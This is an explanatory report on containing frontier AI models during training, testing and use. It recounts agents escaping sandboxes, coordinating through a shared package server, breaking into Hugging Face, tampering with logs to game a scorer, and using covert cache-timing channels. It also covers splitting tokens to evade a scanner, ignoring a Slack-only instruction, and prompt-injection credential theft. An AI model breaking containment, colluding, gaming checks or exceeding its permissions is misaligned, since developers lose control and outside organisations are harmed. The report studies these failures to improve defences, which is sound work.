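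The coding agent uses the same weights, so it needs the same protection from theft. But the threat now comes from the model itself, or from someone who has planted instructions in a file it will read, rather than from a malicious customer. The harm might be damaged code or leaked credentials. The published rules require little in this case. OpenAI's misalignment safeguards apply to "large-scale" internal deployment, which might not include a trial with twenty engineers. Google DeepMind's cyber level requires no deployment mitigations for internal use at all. OpenAI's August rule was written for research environments, and ordinary coding is not cyber-related work. The company would have to decide for itself to limit the agent's account to the repositories it needs.

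In the cyber evaluation, the adversary is a model that testers have told to find and exploit flaws, with its refusals switched off. It could attack outside systems or the company's own, and anyone who stole this version would not have to remove the refusals. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the strictness depends heavily on how capable the company expects the model to become. If it expects the model to reach Critical, section 4.4 requires extra safeguards immediately. If it expects the model to stop just short of Critical, the High rules apply, and they don't specifically require the company to contain a model during an evaluation. The August rule removes this dependence by requiring the strictest security for any cyber evaluation.

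So the evaluation, which no customer ever sees, needs the tightest containment of the three, and the public product needs the least.

### Do the thresholds come too late?

Critics can fairly object that companies designed their thresholds for release decisions, while some of the worst risks now arise in training and testing. The July incident supports this objection. OpenAI did not name the models that broke into Hugging Face in its posts about Astra, but they were rated High at most, because Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, was not involved, and the company had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

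Some of the models may have had no rating. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) refers to an unreleased model, and OpenAI's framework requires a full assessment only before deployment. During development, the company picks a version to assess if it forecasts that development itself could pose a severe risk. Either way, the break-in happened below the level at which the framework would have required extra safeguards during development.

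A later experiment makes the rating look even less useful as a guide to containment. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that the July agents had been running and added security infrastructure as bait, which a model could try to compromise instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A company that set its limits by capability alone would have given more freedom to the model that was more inclined to break out. OpenAI ran the test itself in a simulated environment, so Astra's perfect score deserves limited weight, but those limitations don't easily explain Sol's result.

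Even thresholds that work as intended can trigger limits too late. When OpenAI paused the Astra activities that fell short of its new requirements, the model was already in use in environments the company no longer considered secure enough. Google DeepMind runs some of its checks for increased capability at the end of a post-training run, which is too late to set limits for that run, including its reinforcement learning.

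Companies can reply that their frameworks already covered development to some extent. METR identified testing during training and commitments to halt development among the frameworks' common elements. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to leave a margin. These provisions help, but they all depend on someone noticing in time that a model is getting close to a threshold.

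OpenAI's better reply is that it later relied less on thresholds. In September it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required researchers to link every research workload involving an agent to an approved safety case. Under a rule like this, the company has to justify the limits before the work starts, whatever the model's rating. The objection is therefore right about the 2025 text but much weaker against OpenAI's current research practice, where the strictness of the limits depends largely on how demanding the approval is.

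Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed a different kind of threshold. According to the Greek trade publication InfoCom, they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set limit. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so such a limit could take effect early. But perplexity is not directly connected to any particular harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

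### The cost of strict limits

Strict limits disrupt research, so a company has to choose where to apply them. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that the disruption is severe, at least when a company adopts the limits in a hurry. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

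The pauses also delayed safety research. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work. This was the right order, but some safety research still had to wait for the same engineers as everything else. After the September breach, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, this time for 11 days.

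OpenAI had to rebuild its research environments while people were waiting to use them, and much of the disruption seems to have come from starting late. A company that built the stricter environment before its models needed it would still pay for the engineering, and researchers would still find it less convenient, but fewer of them would be idle. This is a practical reason to set limits based on forecasts and the type of work instead of waiting for a confirmed rating.

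Strict limits can also make a company less competitive. OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards, and it wants common standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. (Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models, by six weeks, but said this had nothing to do with any security incident.) Google DeepMind similarly recommends SL4 but says the whole field must adopt it. The concern is legitimate, but any company can also use it to put off an expensive measure until its rivals act.

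Strict limits can also disrupt customers' legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the restrictions will block some work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, particularly long-running ones.

At some point, making the limits stricter may not be worth the drawbacks. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed physically disconnecting data centres from the internet with Fortune. He said companies would then have to station research teams at data centres around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would justify doing so.

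## Isolating the environments where models are trained and tested

Air-gapping, or physically disconnecting a data centre, is the extreme form of isolation. OpenAI instead encloses its models in nested barriers, with a sandbox around the code, a virtual machine around the sandbox, and a network perimeter around the whole computer cluster. A model can sometimes get around all of these if the machines inside the perimeter share a service that has its own connection to the outside. Such a service was OpenAI's weak point in July 2026.

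### The sandbox and the virtual machine

Inside the sandbox, a model's code gets an account with few privileges and the files for its own task. It has no permission to change system settings or look into another agent's run. This prevents most ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting a folder it mistook for its own.

A sandbox works only if the other programs inside it are as restricted as the agent. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from training. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time, but the page had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser was running with root privileges, the highest level of permission on a machine. It used these privileges to take control of the machine and change the time. The training process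 rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely.

The main drawback of a tight sandbox is that it can break tasks. An agent that cannot install a package or open a link may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, and it may also try to get around the restriction. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings especially often when expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. A company that tightens a sandbox therefore has to check that agents can still do their tasks inside it, which is a lot of work at the scale of a frontier training run. Otherwise, tightening it may lead to more attempts to break out.

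A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system. If code escapes from a sandbox inside a virtual machine, it controls that virtual machine but not the physical computer or the other virtual machines on it. This protection depends on the hypervisor, the program that divides the physical computer among the virtual machines. A hypervisor is usually much smaller than an operating system and has fewer flaws for an attacker to find, but it still has some. When OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, some escaped from small virtual machines by combining several flaws, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

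Other agents passed messages between machines that were supposed to be separate. They changed the data in a processor's cache and timed how long it took to load, according to Engadget. This kind of leak comes from sharing hardware, so fixing the hypervisor may not stop it. Giving every agent its own processor would be more thorough but expensive. OpenAI added checks to its monitoring for models that try to collaborate.

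Virtual machines also use more memory than containers and take longer to start, which adds up when a training run needs many of them. Smaller ones, called micro virtual machines, reduce this overhead.

### The perimeter around the cluster

The network perimeter controls which connections can leave the cluster. Its designers assume that the inner barriers may fail. If an agent takes over its virtual machine and tries to contact a website, the perimeter should still block the connection. OpenAI says it aims to leave few or no paths out of a cluster, even when an attacker controls all of it.

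The perimeter must be configured correctly. In September, a single wrong setting let a model in training reach the internet. The model must also be unable to change the settings. In a cloud data centre, software defines the network, so anyone with a sufficiently powerful account can open a new route with a few commands. An agent that obtained such an account could remove its own boundary. OpenAI responded to this risk in August with firewalls that work independently of its network gateways, and with controls meant to stop any workload or compromised service from creating new outgoing paths.

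Isolation mostly burdens researchers. According to InfoCom, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that training requires access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. The perimeter therefore has to let through a lot of legitimate traffic, and what counts as legitimate keeps changing. The engineer complained that almost every post about the subject drew five to ten comments asking why OpenAI didn't just unplug the models. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* noted that the engineer still considered sandboxing a tractable problem.

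### Shared services and their own connections

Suppose a company allows its sandboxes to contact only three internal services: a package server, a logging server and a login server. The package server downloads software from public websites, the logging server sends copies of its records to an outside analysis firm, and the login server communicates with every internal system that uses it. An agent that finds a flaw in one of these services may be able to make it forward requests, and so reach anything the service can reach. Security engineers call this transitive access. To assess a list of permitted services, a reviewer needs to know what each service can contact, whether agents can write to it, and who else uses it.

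Shared services can also connect agents to each other. If two agents in separate sandboxes can both write files to the same server, one can leave a message for the other without breaking out of its sandbox.

Removing a shared service eliminates both problems, but someone then has to replace what it did. Without a package server, engineers must install everything a task could need before it starts, and an agent that needs anything else can't get it. Some services are even harder to give up because other safeguards depend on them. If a company removed its logging server, the people monitoring the agents would lose much of what they rely on. TechCentral.ie notes that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

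After July, OpenAI reduced the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. When its red-teaming agents attacked the remaining services, nearly all of them had flaws that opened a limited route to the internet, Business Standard reported. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions. Because OpenAI had deliberately kept only these few connections, having just learned how dangerous they could be, an older list of permitted services that nobody has reviewed in this way is probably worse.

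### A filtered connection or none

A company that wants its models to learn from the web can connect them through a service that checks each request before passing it on. OpenAI had one, called WebCache, for research workloads that needed web content. A filter lets agents practise on something close to the real internet, and fewer tasks break.

The difficulty is that harmless and harmful requests can go to the same website. On 26 May 2026, agents with access to WebCache found six login tokens that users of Hugging Face had accidentally exposed in public. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, and one agent then set up a small program there that forwarded requests to other sites. The filter had let them contact a legitimate website, the website let account holders run programs, and the program could contact other sites on the agents' behalf. (OpenAI has no evidence that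 this activity was connected to the July break-in.)

A filter that allowed agents to read pages but not to send anything would have been stricter. Agents can still send information out under such a filter, though, by including a message in the web address they request. OpenAI describes agents that communicated in roughly this way, by writing questions and answers to each other into web addresses.

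If a sandbox has no internet connection, nobody has to judge individual requests. Monitoring is also easier, because any traffic from the sandbox to the internet is a sign that something has gone wrong, whereas a monitor on a filtered connection has to pick out the few bad requests among many ordinary ones. The drawback is that the environment is less realistic.

In August OpenAI barred high-risk or untrusted workloads from direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for workflows that needed it. Other research could still fetch live pages through that service if someone approved the case. This division is sensible, but it relies heavily on the judgment of whoever grants the approvals. By October the company had decided that frontier training should have no live internet access.

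### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In each task, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. Each agent had its own container without direct internet access, but it could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package server. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to download the packages.

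The test relied mainly on the sandbox to contain the agents. The classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity were off, and OpenAI's monitors for the models' written reasoning did not cover the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the test also lacked the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. In a later test, those instructions and software made the models less likely to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

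The problem began in training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file on the server. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a protein database file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them shared Artifactory credentials with write access. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access around that time.

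In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. The next day, OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The leaders handling the response did not realise that agents had been communicating through the server, or understand why that mattered. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

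By 8 July agents were on the internet again, through the same server, and had rebuilt the message board. The next day, two agents independently broke out of their sandboxes and gained full control of the virtual machine around them. One tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It then connected through Artifactory, a server that it could still use and that had its own internet connection.

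Over the following days, the agents found more exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the message board. They combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They also used another organisation's customer account to store files and took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public.

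From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The cluster supported the company's virtual machine environments, so the agents now controlled part of the system that was supposed to isolate them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

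OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. There is good evidence for each. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. But these factors don't explain why the isolation failed. Agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet in May, taken it over in June and knocked it offline in early July. The individual flaws were new, but before the break-in OpenAI already had several reasons to doubt that the server was a secure boundary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

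The history also shows why leaks are particularly harmful in training. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the internet access existed, and the model probed its environment more often over one training run. An agent that earns a reward by using a leak is more likely to look for one next time, even after the original leak is closed.

### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

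OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. They worked at the company for a total of six days and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Nearly 700 took part in the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026), so several hundred used the board without joining in. OpenAI found that some of these had refused outright, reasoning that what the others were doing was unethical.

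Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheat, and even tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's account supports this conclusion. Some agents had read the public description of ExploitGym, which says that the scorer checks how an agent obtained the flag. OpenAI's internal version didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

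This makes it risky to relax isolation when a task seems to give a model no reason to leave its environment. The engineers who set up ExploitGym could have listed everything an agent needed to solve it, and they probably would not have included a better understanding of a scoring rule. Because a model can be wrong about what would help it, a company would have to predict those mistakes in addition to what the task requires.

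OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That leaves out the first message board, the takeover of Artifactory in June and most of the week in which agents attacked OpenAI's own cluster. These periods matter most for working out how long the isolation had been failing, and the detailed account of them comes from OpenAI. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions, but this is reassuring only about the week they studied.

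### What OpenAI changed, and why independence matters

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It required all workloads in the affected research environment to use micro virtual machines and initially blocked all their outgoing connections. It also cut off the environment's access to the Artifactory server, which it later removed. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had tried repairing the server, but agents regained internet access within a day of the evaluations resuming. Repairing a shared service fixes only the flaws its owners know about, so it offers little protection against a model tasked with finding new ones.

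OpenAI's longer-term design has two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services so they don't offer an easier route out. It has expanded its monitoring and alignment training, and says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The stated principle is that controls should overlap and be independent of one another. A single service shared between controls can undo much of their protection.

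Suppose a company runs agents in a sandbox one million times, and an agent escapes once in every 100,000 runs. The company should expect 10 escapes (1,000,000 × 1/100,000). It then adds a network block that fails once in every 1,000 attempts. If the two barriers fail independently, the expected number of agents that reach the internet falls to 0.01 (10 × 1/1,000), or one per 100 million runs. But if both barriers rely on the same package server, and any flaw that lets an agent out of the sandbox also lets it through the block, then the block stops none of the escapes and the expected number is still 10.

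Partial dependence is probably more common, and it also adds a lot of risk. If one in ten of the sandbox's failures involves the shared server, one of the 10 escapes also gets past the network block. The other nine add only 0.009 (9 × 1/1,000). The total is about one escape past both barriers, a hundred times as many as with independent barriers. Making the network block ten times more reliable would barely change this, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes through the server. Removing the server would reduce the risk much more.

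Even this calculation understates the risk in a case like the one in July, because it assumes that each run is independent. The message board let one agent's discovery help hundreds of others, so further escapes became more likely after the first. To prevent this, a company has to isolate agents from each other as well as from the internet.

### The offline world

In October 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved web pages that its models now use in training instead of the live internet. Agents still get browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, so they can practise searching, browsing and using applications without accessing a real website. They can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised.

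OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says that the model that reached the internet on 20 September did so by finding a way out of the offline environment. The company had therefore tried offline training, seen it fail once and strengthened it before the announcement.

Offline training should also reduce one of the causes of the July incident. The May agents started probing Artifactory because their tasks depended on files they couldn't get. With a large enough collection of saved material, fewer tasks should lack something they need. The collection will never contain everything, so OpenAI is also training models to say when a task is broken and stop.

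OpenAI may be right that it can do most training and testing this way, but a saved page does not change, and it cannot process an order or reject a password unless someone has built a simulation that does. This limitation matters because OpenAI's recent models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps on a customer's behalf. A model trained entirely offline will first use the live web at a later stage, when people may already depend on it, so OpenAI will find out later than before if the model behaves badly there.

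An offline version of the web that is out of date or missing pages may give a model a clue that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express. This check is more important in offline environments.

OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company has not described those improvements. OpenAI's standard requires it to always be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet. A model that could contact only one outside service might not violate this standard, because such limited access might not count as "arbitrary".

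In a similar step, Anthropic recently disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie. InfoCom reports that Anthropic's restrictions began two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

### Misconfiguration, deliberate access and defeated barriers

Other developers and evaluators have also had incidents, and reports tend to group them as models "escaping", which hides important differences in their causes. A model may get out because someone made a mistake in the settings, because someone chose to give it access, or because it defeated a barrier that was working as intended.

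Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. In one of them, a malicious software package from the model Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Mint's *When AI goes rogue* calls the breaches at both Anthropic and OpenAI inadvertent, which is fair to the companies' intentions but makes the causes sound more alike than they were.

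If each of Anthropic's cases came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. This low rate is not a reliable guide to the future, because failures of this kind tend to cluster. A wrong setting can affect every run in the same environment. Developers can address this by checking the settings automatically before each run and whenever anyone changes the environment. A single inspection at the start is inadequate because, as OpenAI's technical report notes, several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks can combine to create a gap.

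The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in some test runs. No barrier failed in those runs, and no patch would have prevented what the models did online. An evaluator in this position has to decide whether the test needs the live internet. If it does, the evaluator can limit access to particular sites, have someone watch the run, and make sure it can be stopped quickly. Some tests may well justify the risk, especially those meant to show how a model behaves under realistic conditions.

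In OpenAI's July incident, the agents defeated a barrier by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which better settings would not have removed. The company needed either an additional barrier that did not depend on the package server or no package server at all. The May message board, however, was a case of deliberate access, because OpenAI had given the agents credentials that let them write files. A single incident can therefore need more than one kind of fix.

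| Cause | Examples | What went wrong | Suitable fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's three cases; OpenAI's September incident | A setting allowed more than its owners intended | Check settings before every run and after every change |
| Deliberate access | UK AI Security Institute runs with the internet on; OpenAI's shared credentials in May | The permission covered more than the evaluator or developer had thought through | Withdraw or narrow the permission, or supervise its use |
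| Defeated barrier | OpenAI's package server in July | Agents found an unknown flaw in a barrier that people trusted | Add an independent barrier or remove the service |

The cases involving Meta and Google models differ because they happened at an outside evaluator, where a developer cannot fix the problem by improving its own network. The developer can make access to the model conditional on the evaluator's isolation, and ask for evidence of that isolation before sending a model with its refusals switched off. The evaluator may have far fewer security engineers than the developer, yet it needs equally strong containment for the same model. If developers respond by sending outside evaluators only weaker or more restricted versions, containment gets easier, but the evaluators learn less about what the model can do.

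## Limiting permissions and data when a model does real work

An agent that fixes bugs needs the code and often also messages describing the bug, the files the program works on, and documentation from the web. Full isolation would cut off all of these, so a company whose staff or customers use a model for practical work has to decide which permissions to give it. OpenAI's employees can connect a model to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's summary of the company's November post. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

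Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do, which engineers call the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but each new ability or permission increases the blast radius. Narrow permissions limit the damage even from failures nobody foresaw.

### One bug, two sets of permissions

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug that prints the wrong date on her company's invoices. The easiest way is to run the agent under her own login, which carries permissions she has accumulated over six years. She could instead give it a token, a temporary digital key, that works for two hours and only in one repository.

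| | Engineer's full credentials | Two-hour token for one repository |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | 40 repositories, her email and Slack messages, the customer database | The invoice repository |
| What it can change | Any of the 40 repositories, the live invoicing system, customer records | A separate branch of the invoice repository, which goes live only after a colleague approves it |
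| What it can send | Messages in her name, and data to any website | Code to the company's own repository server |
| When access ends | When she changes her password or leaves | After two hours |

Now suppose the fault is really in a shared date library, kept in another repository and used by twelve other programs. With the full credentials, the agent can edit the library and deploy the change. The invoices are correct by lunchtime, but any program that relied on the old behaviour breaks. With the token, the agent can't open the library, so it reports the problem and the engineer issues a second token, which might take her ten minutes.

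The difference is larger if someone has planted an instruction in the bug report, an attack called prompt injection. An agent with the full credentials could copy the customer database to the attacker's website. An agent with the token can't access the database or connect to the website. It could still write a bad fix or deliberately introduce a flaw, and catching that would depend on how carefully the colleague reads the code.

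### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

The engineer could instead lend the agent her login and tell it to stay inside the invoice repository. This would usually work, but an instruction only changes what a model tends to do, and that tendency can weaken over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions went on. A repository server applies the same rule to a token throughout the task.

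Training makes models harder to mislead. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. When they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts, the rate rose to between 5% and 6%. That is a strong result for a model, but most attackers can make 100 attempts.

A test at Anthropic in February 2026 went much worse. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards that judge an action by what the user wants did not flag the request, because it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment,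 such as blocking the outgoing connection or access to the credentials file, would have prevented this.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that models with stronger alignment might need fewer access restrictions. That may be true when the danger comes from the model's own aims. But in the February test, the agent was doing what its user had asked, and Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same script would have done it too.

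### Identity, scope and expiry

When an agent works under a person's login, the logs record its actions as that person's. If the invoice agent deletes a folder, the log shows the engineer's name, and the company can't cut off the agent without locking her out too. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems. The new account also starts with no permissions, so someone has to add each one deliberately.

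One way to limit an agent's permissions is to give it a service account, which Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes as a single-purpose identity with least privilege and no person attached. This suits agents that do the same job every day, such as sorting support tickets or reviewing code. It fits a general assistant less well, because the assistant's job is whatever its user is doing. Anthropic has not settled whether such an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and thinks the answer may be a blend. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, is already something of a compromise. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the agent gets a token with fewer permissions for one session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own access.

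An agent that uses one account for a whole team may reveal data to people who shouldn't see it. If finance staff need the agent to read payroll files, an intern who asks it about salaries may get an answer, unless the agent's permissions depend on who is asking.

Limiting permissions to the task is hard because people rarely know in advance what a task will need. For example, nobody expected the invoice bug to be in the date library. A company can grant broad permissions from the start, which gives most tasks more than they need, or it can grant narrow permissions and add more on request. The second approach works only if someone answers requests quickly. OpenAI found in training that its models probed their surroundings more when something they expected was missing, so a slow answer may be a security problem as well as an annoyance.

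Credentials that expire limit how long a theft or mistake can continue. Anthropic cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident involving an insider. A thief who steals the invoice token at a random point in its two-hour life has an average of one hour to use it. If the exposed Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found had also lasted only two hours, they would probably have expired before the agents found them.

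Expiry does less against someone who can obtain a new credential. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that document on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April to get a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. If the key had expired daily, they might have just used the same flaw to get a new one each day.

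### Reading, changing and sending

An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't damage the data. Anthropic considers such an agent suitable for much wider use than one that writes to live systems. Cowork offers three settings for access to a user's files: read only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The last setting prevents some accidents, but overwriting a file with an empty one has much the same effect as deleting it.

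Limits on which files an agent can access are easy to get slightly wrong. For example, the folder a user chose may contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another place on the disk. If the software approves the link because it is inside the folder, and only then follows it, the agent can end up outside the folder. The software has to follow the link first and then check where it leads.

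Reading can also do harm, but an agent can leak confidential data only if it has both seen the data and has a way to send it out. A company can therefore be fairly permissive about one of these if it is strict about the other. It can give an agent customers' addresses if the agent can't contact anyone, or let it browse the whole web if it has seen nothing confidential. Letting an agent read private files and public web pages in the same session is dangerous because the web pages may contain instructions for what to do with the files.

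The usual way to limit where an agent can send data is a list of approved destinations. Anthropic learned from an outside researcher's report that its list for Cowork was too coarse. The agent needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The filter let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was Anthropic.

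Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting permission to use everything available there. It added a checkpoint inside Cowork's virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The virtual machine had worked as intended, but the filter, which Anthropic had written itself, failed. The company warns others to be wary of custom components for this reason. The warning matters because limits outside the model are also software and can be written incorrectly.

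### Approvals and approval fatigue

For some actions, such as deleting records or publishing something, it may be better to ask a person for approval each time. This works well only when such actions are rare.

Claude Code originally let the agent read freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests they approve. In its data, users approved about 93% of requests, but this alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most requests were presumably harmless and a careful user would have approved them too. Stronger evidence is that experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, so some of them may have been supervising it in a different way.

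Anthropic's first remedy was to have Claude Code ask users for permission less often. It used operating system controls to build a sandbox where Claude Code can read files and change those in its working folder without asking, while network access is blocked by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, so users might be more likely to read the ones that remain.

An approval can protect only against actions taken after the user gives it. Claude Code used to load a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could hide a command in those settings that would run as soon as a developer opened the project. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it loads anything from the project.

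### Automatic blocking

Software can also block a prohibited action without asking anyone. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent can then try a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

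Anthropic estimates that auto mode's classifier misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are overeager, the classifier would miss about 2 of those 10 and block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. This is far less disruptive than approving every action by hand, but the most serious action could be among the 2 it misses. Anthropic therefore presents auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

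A block that looks for a fixed pattern may be easier to evade. An OpenAI agent got around a scanner that looked for authentication tokens. The agent split its token into two pieces, disguised them and joined them while the program was running, so the scanner could not find the whole token in one place. The agent could not have done this if the token had been kept out of its environment.

Blocks also fail when someone turns them off for a good reason and nobody turns them back on. From May 2025 to April 2026, people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models through outside suppliers used them without the classifiers that block dangerous biology, because their traffic was labeled for internal use. ai.rud.is reports that this affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched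 the stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse. If the exemption had carried an expiry date, as a short-lived credential does, someone would have had to review it much sooner.

### The posting on public GitHub

The OpenAI model that posted its benchmark results on GitHub, despite an instruction to use only Slack, also had to get past a sandbox that blocked outside access. The model took about an hour to find a vulnerability.

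The model then opened a pull request (a public proposal to change a project's code) containing a new way to adjust the learning rate during training. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. Opus found the pull request, used the method and credited it.

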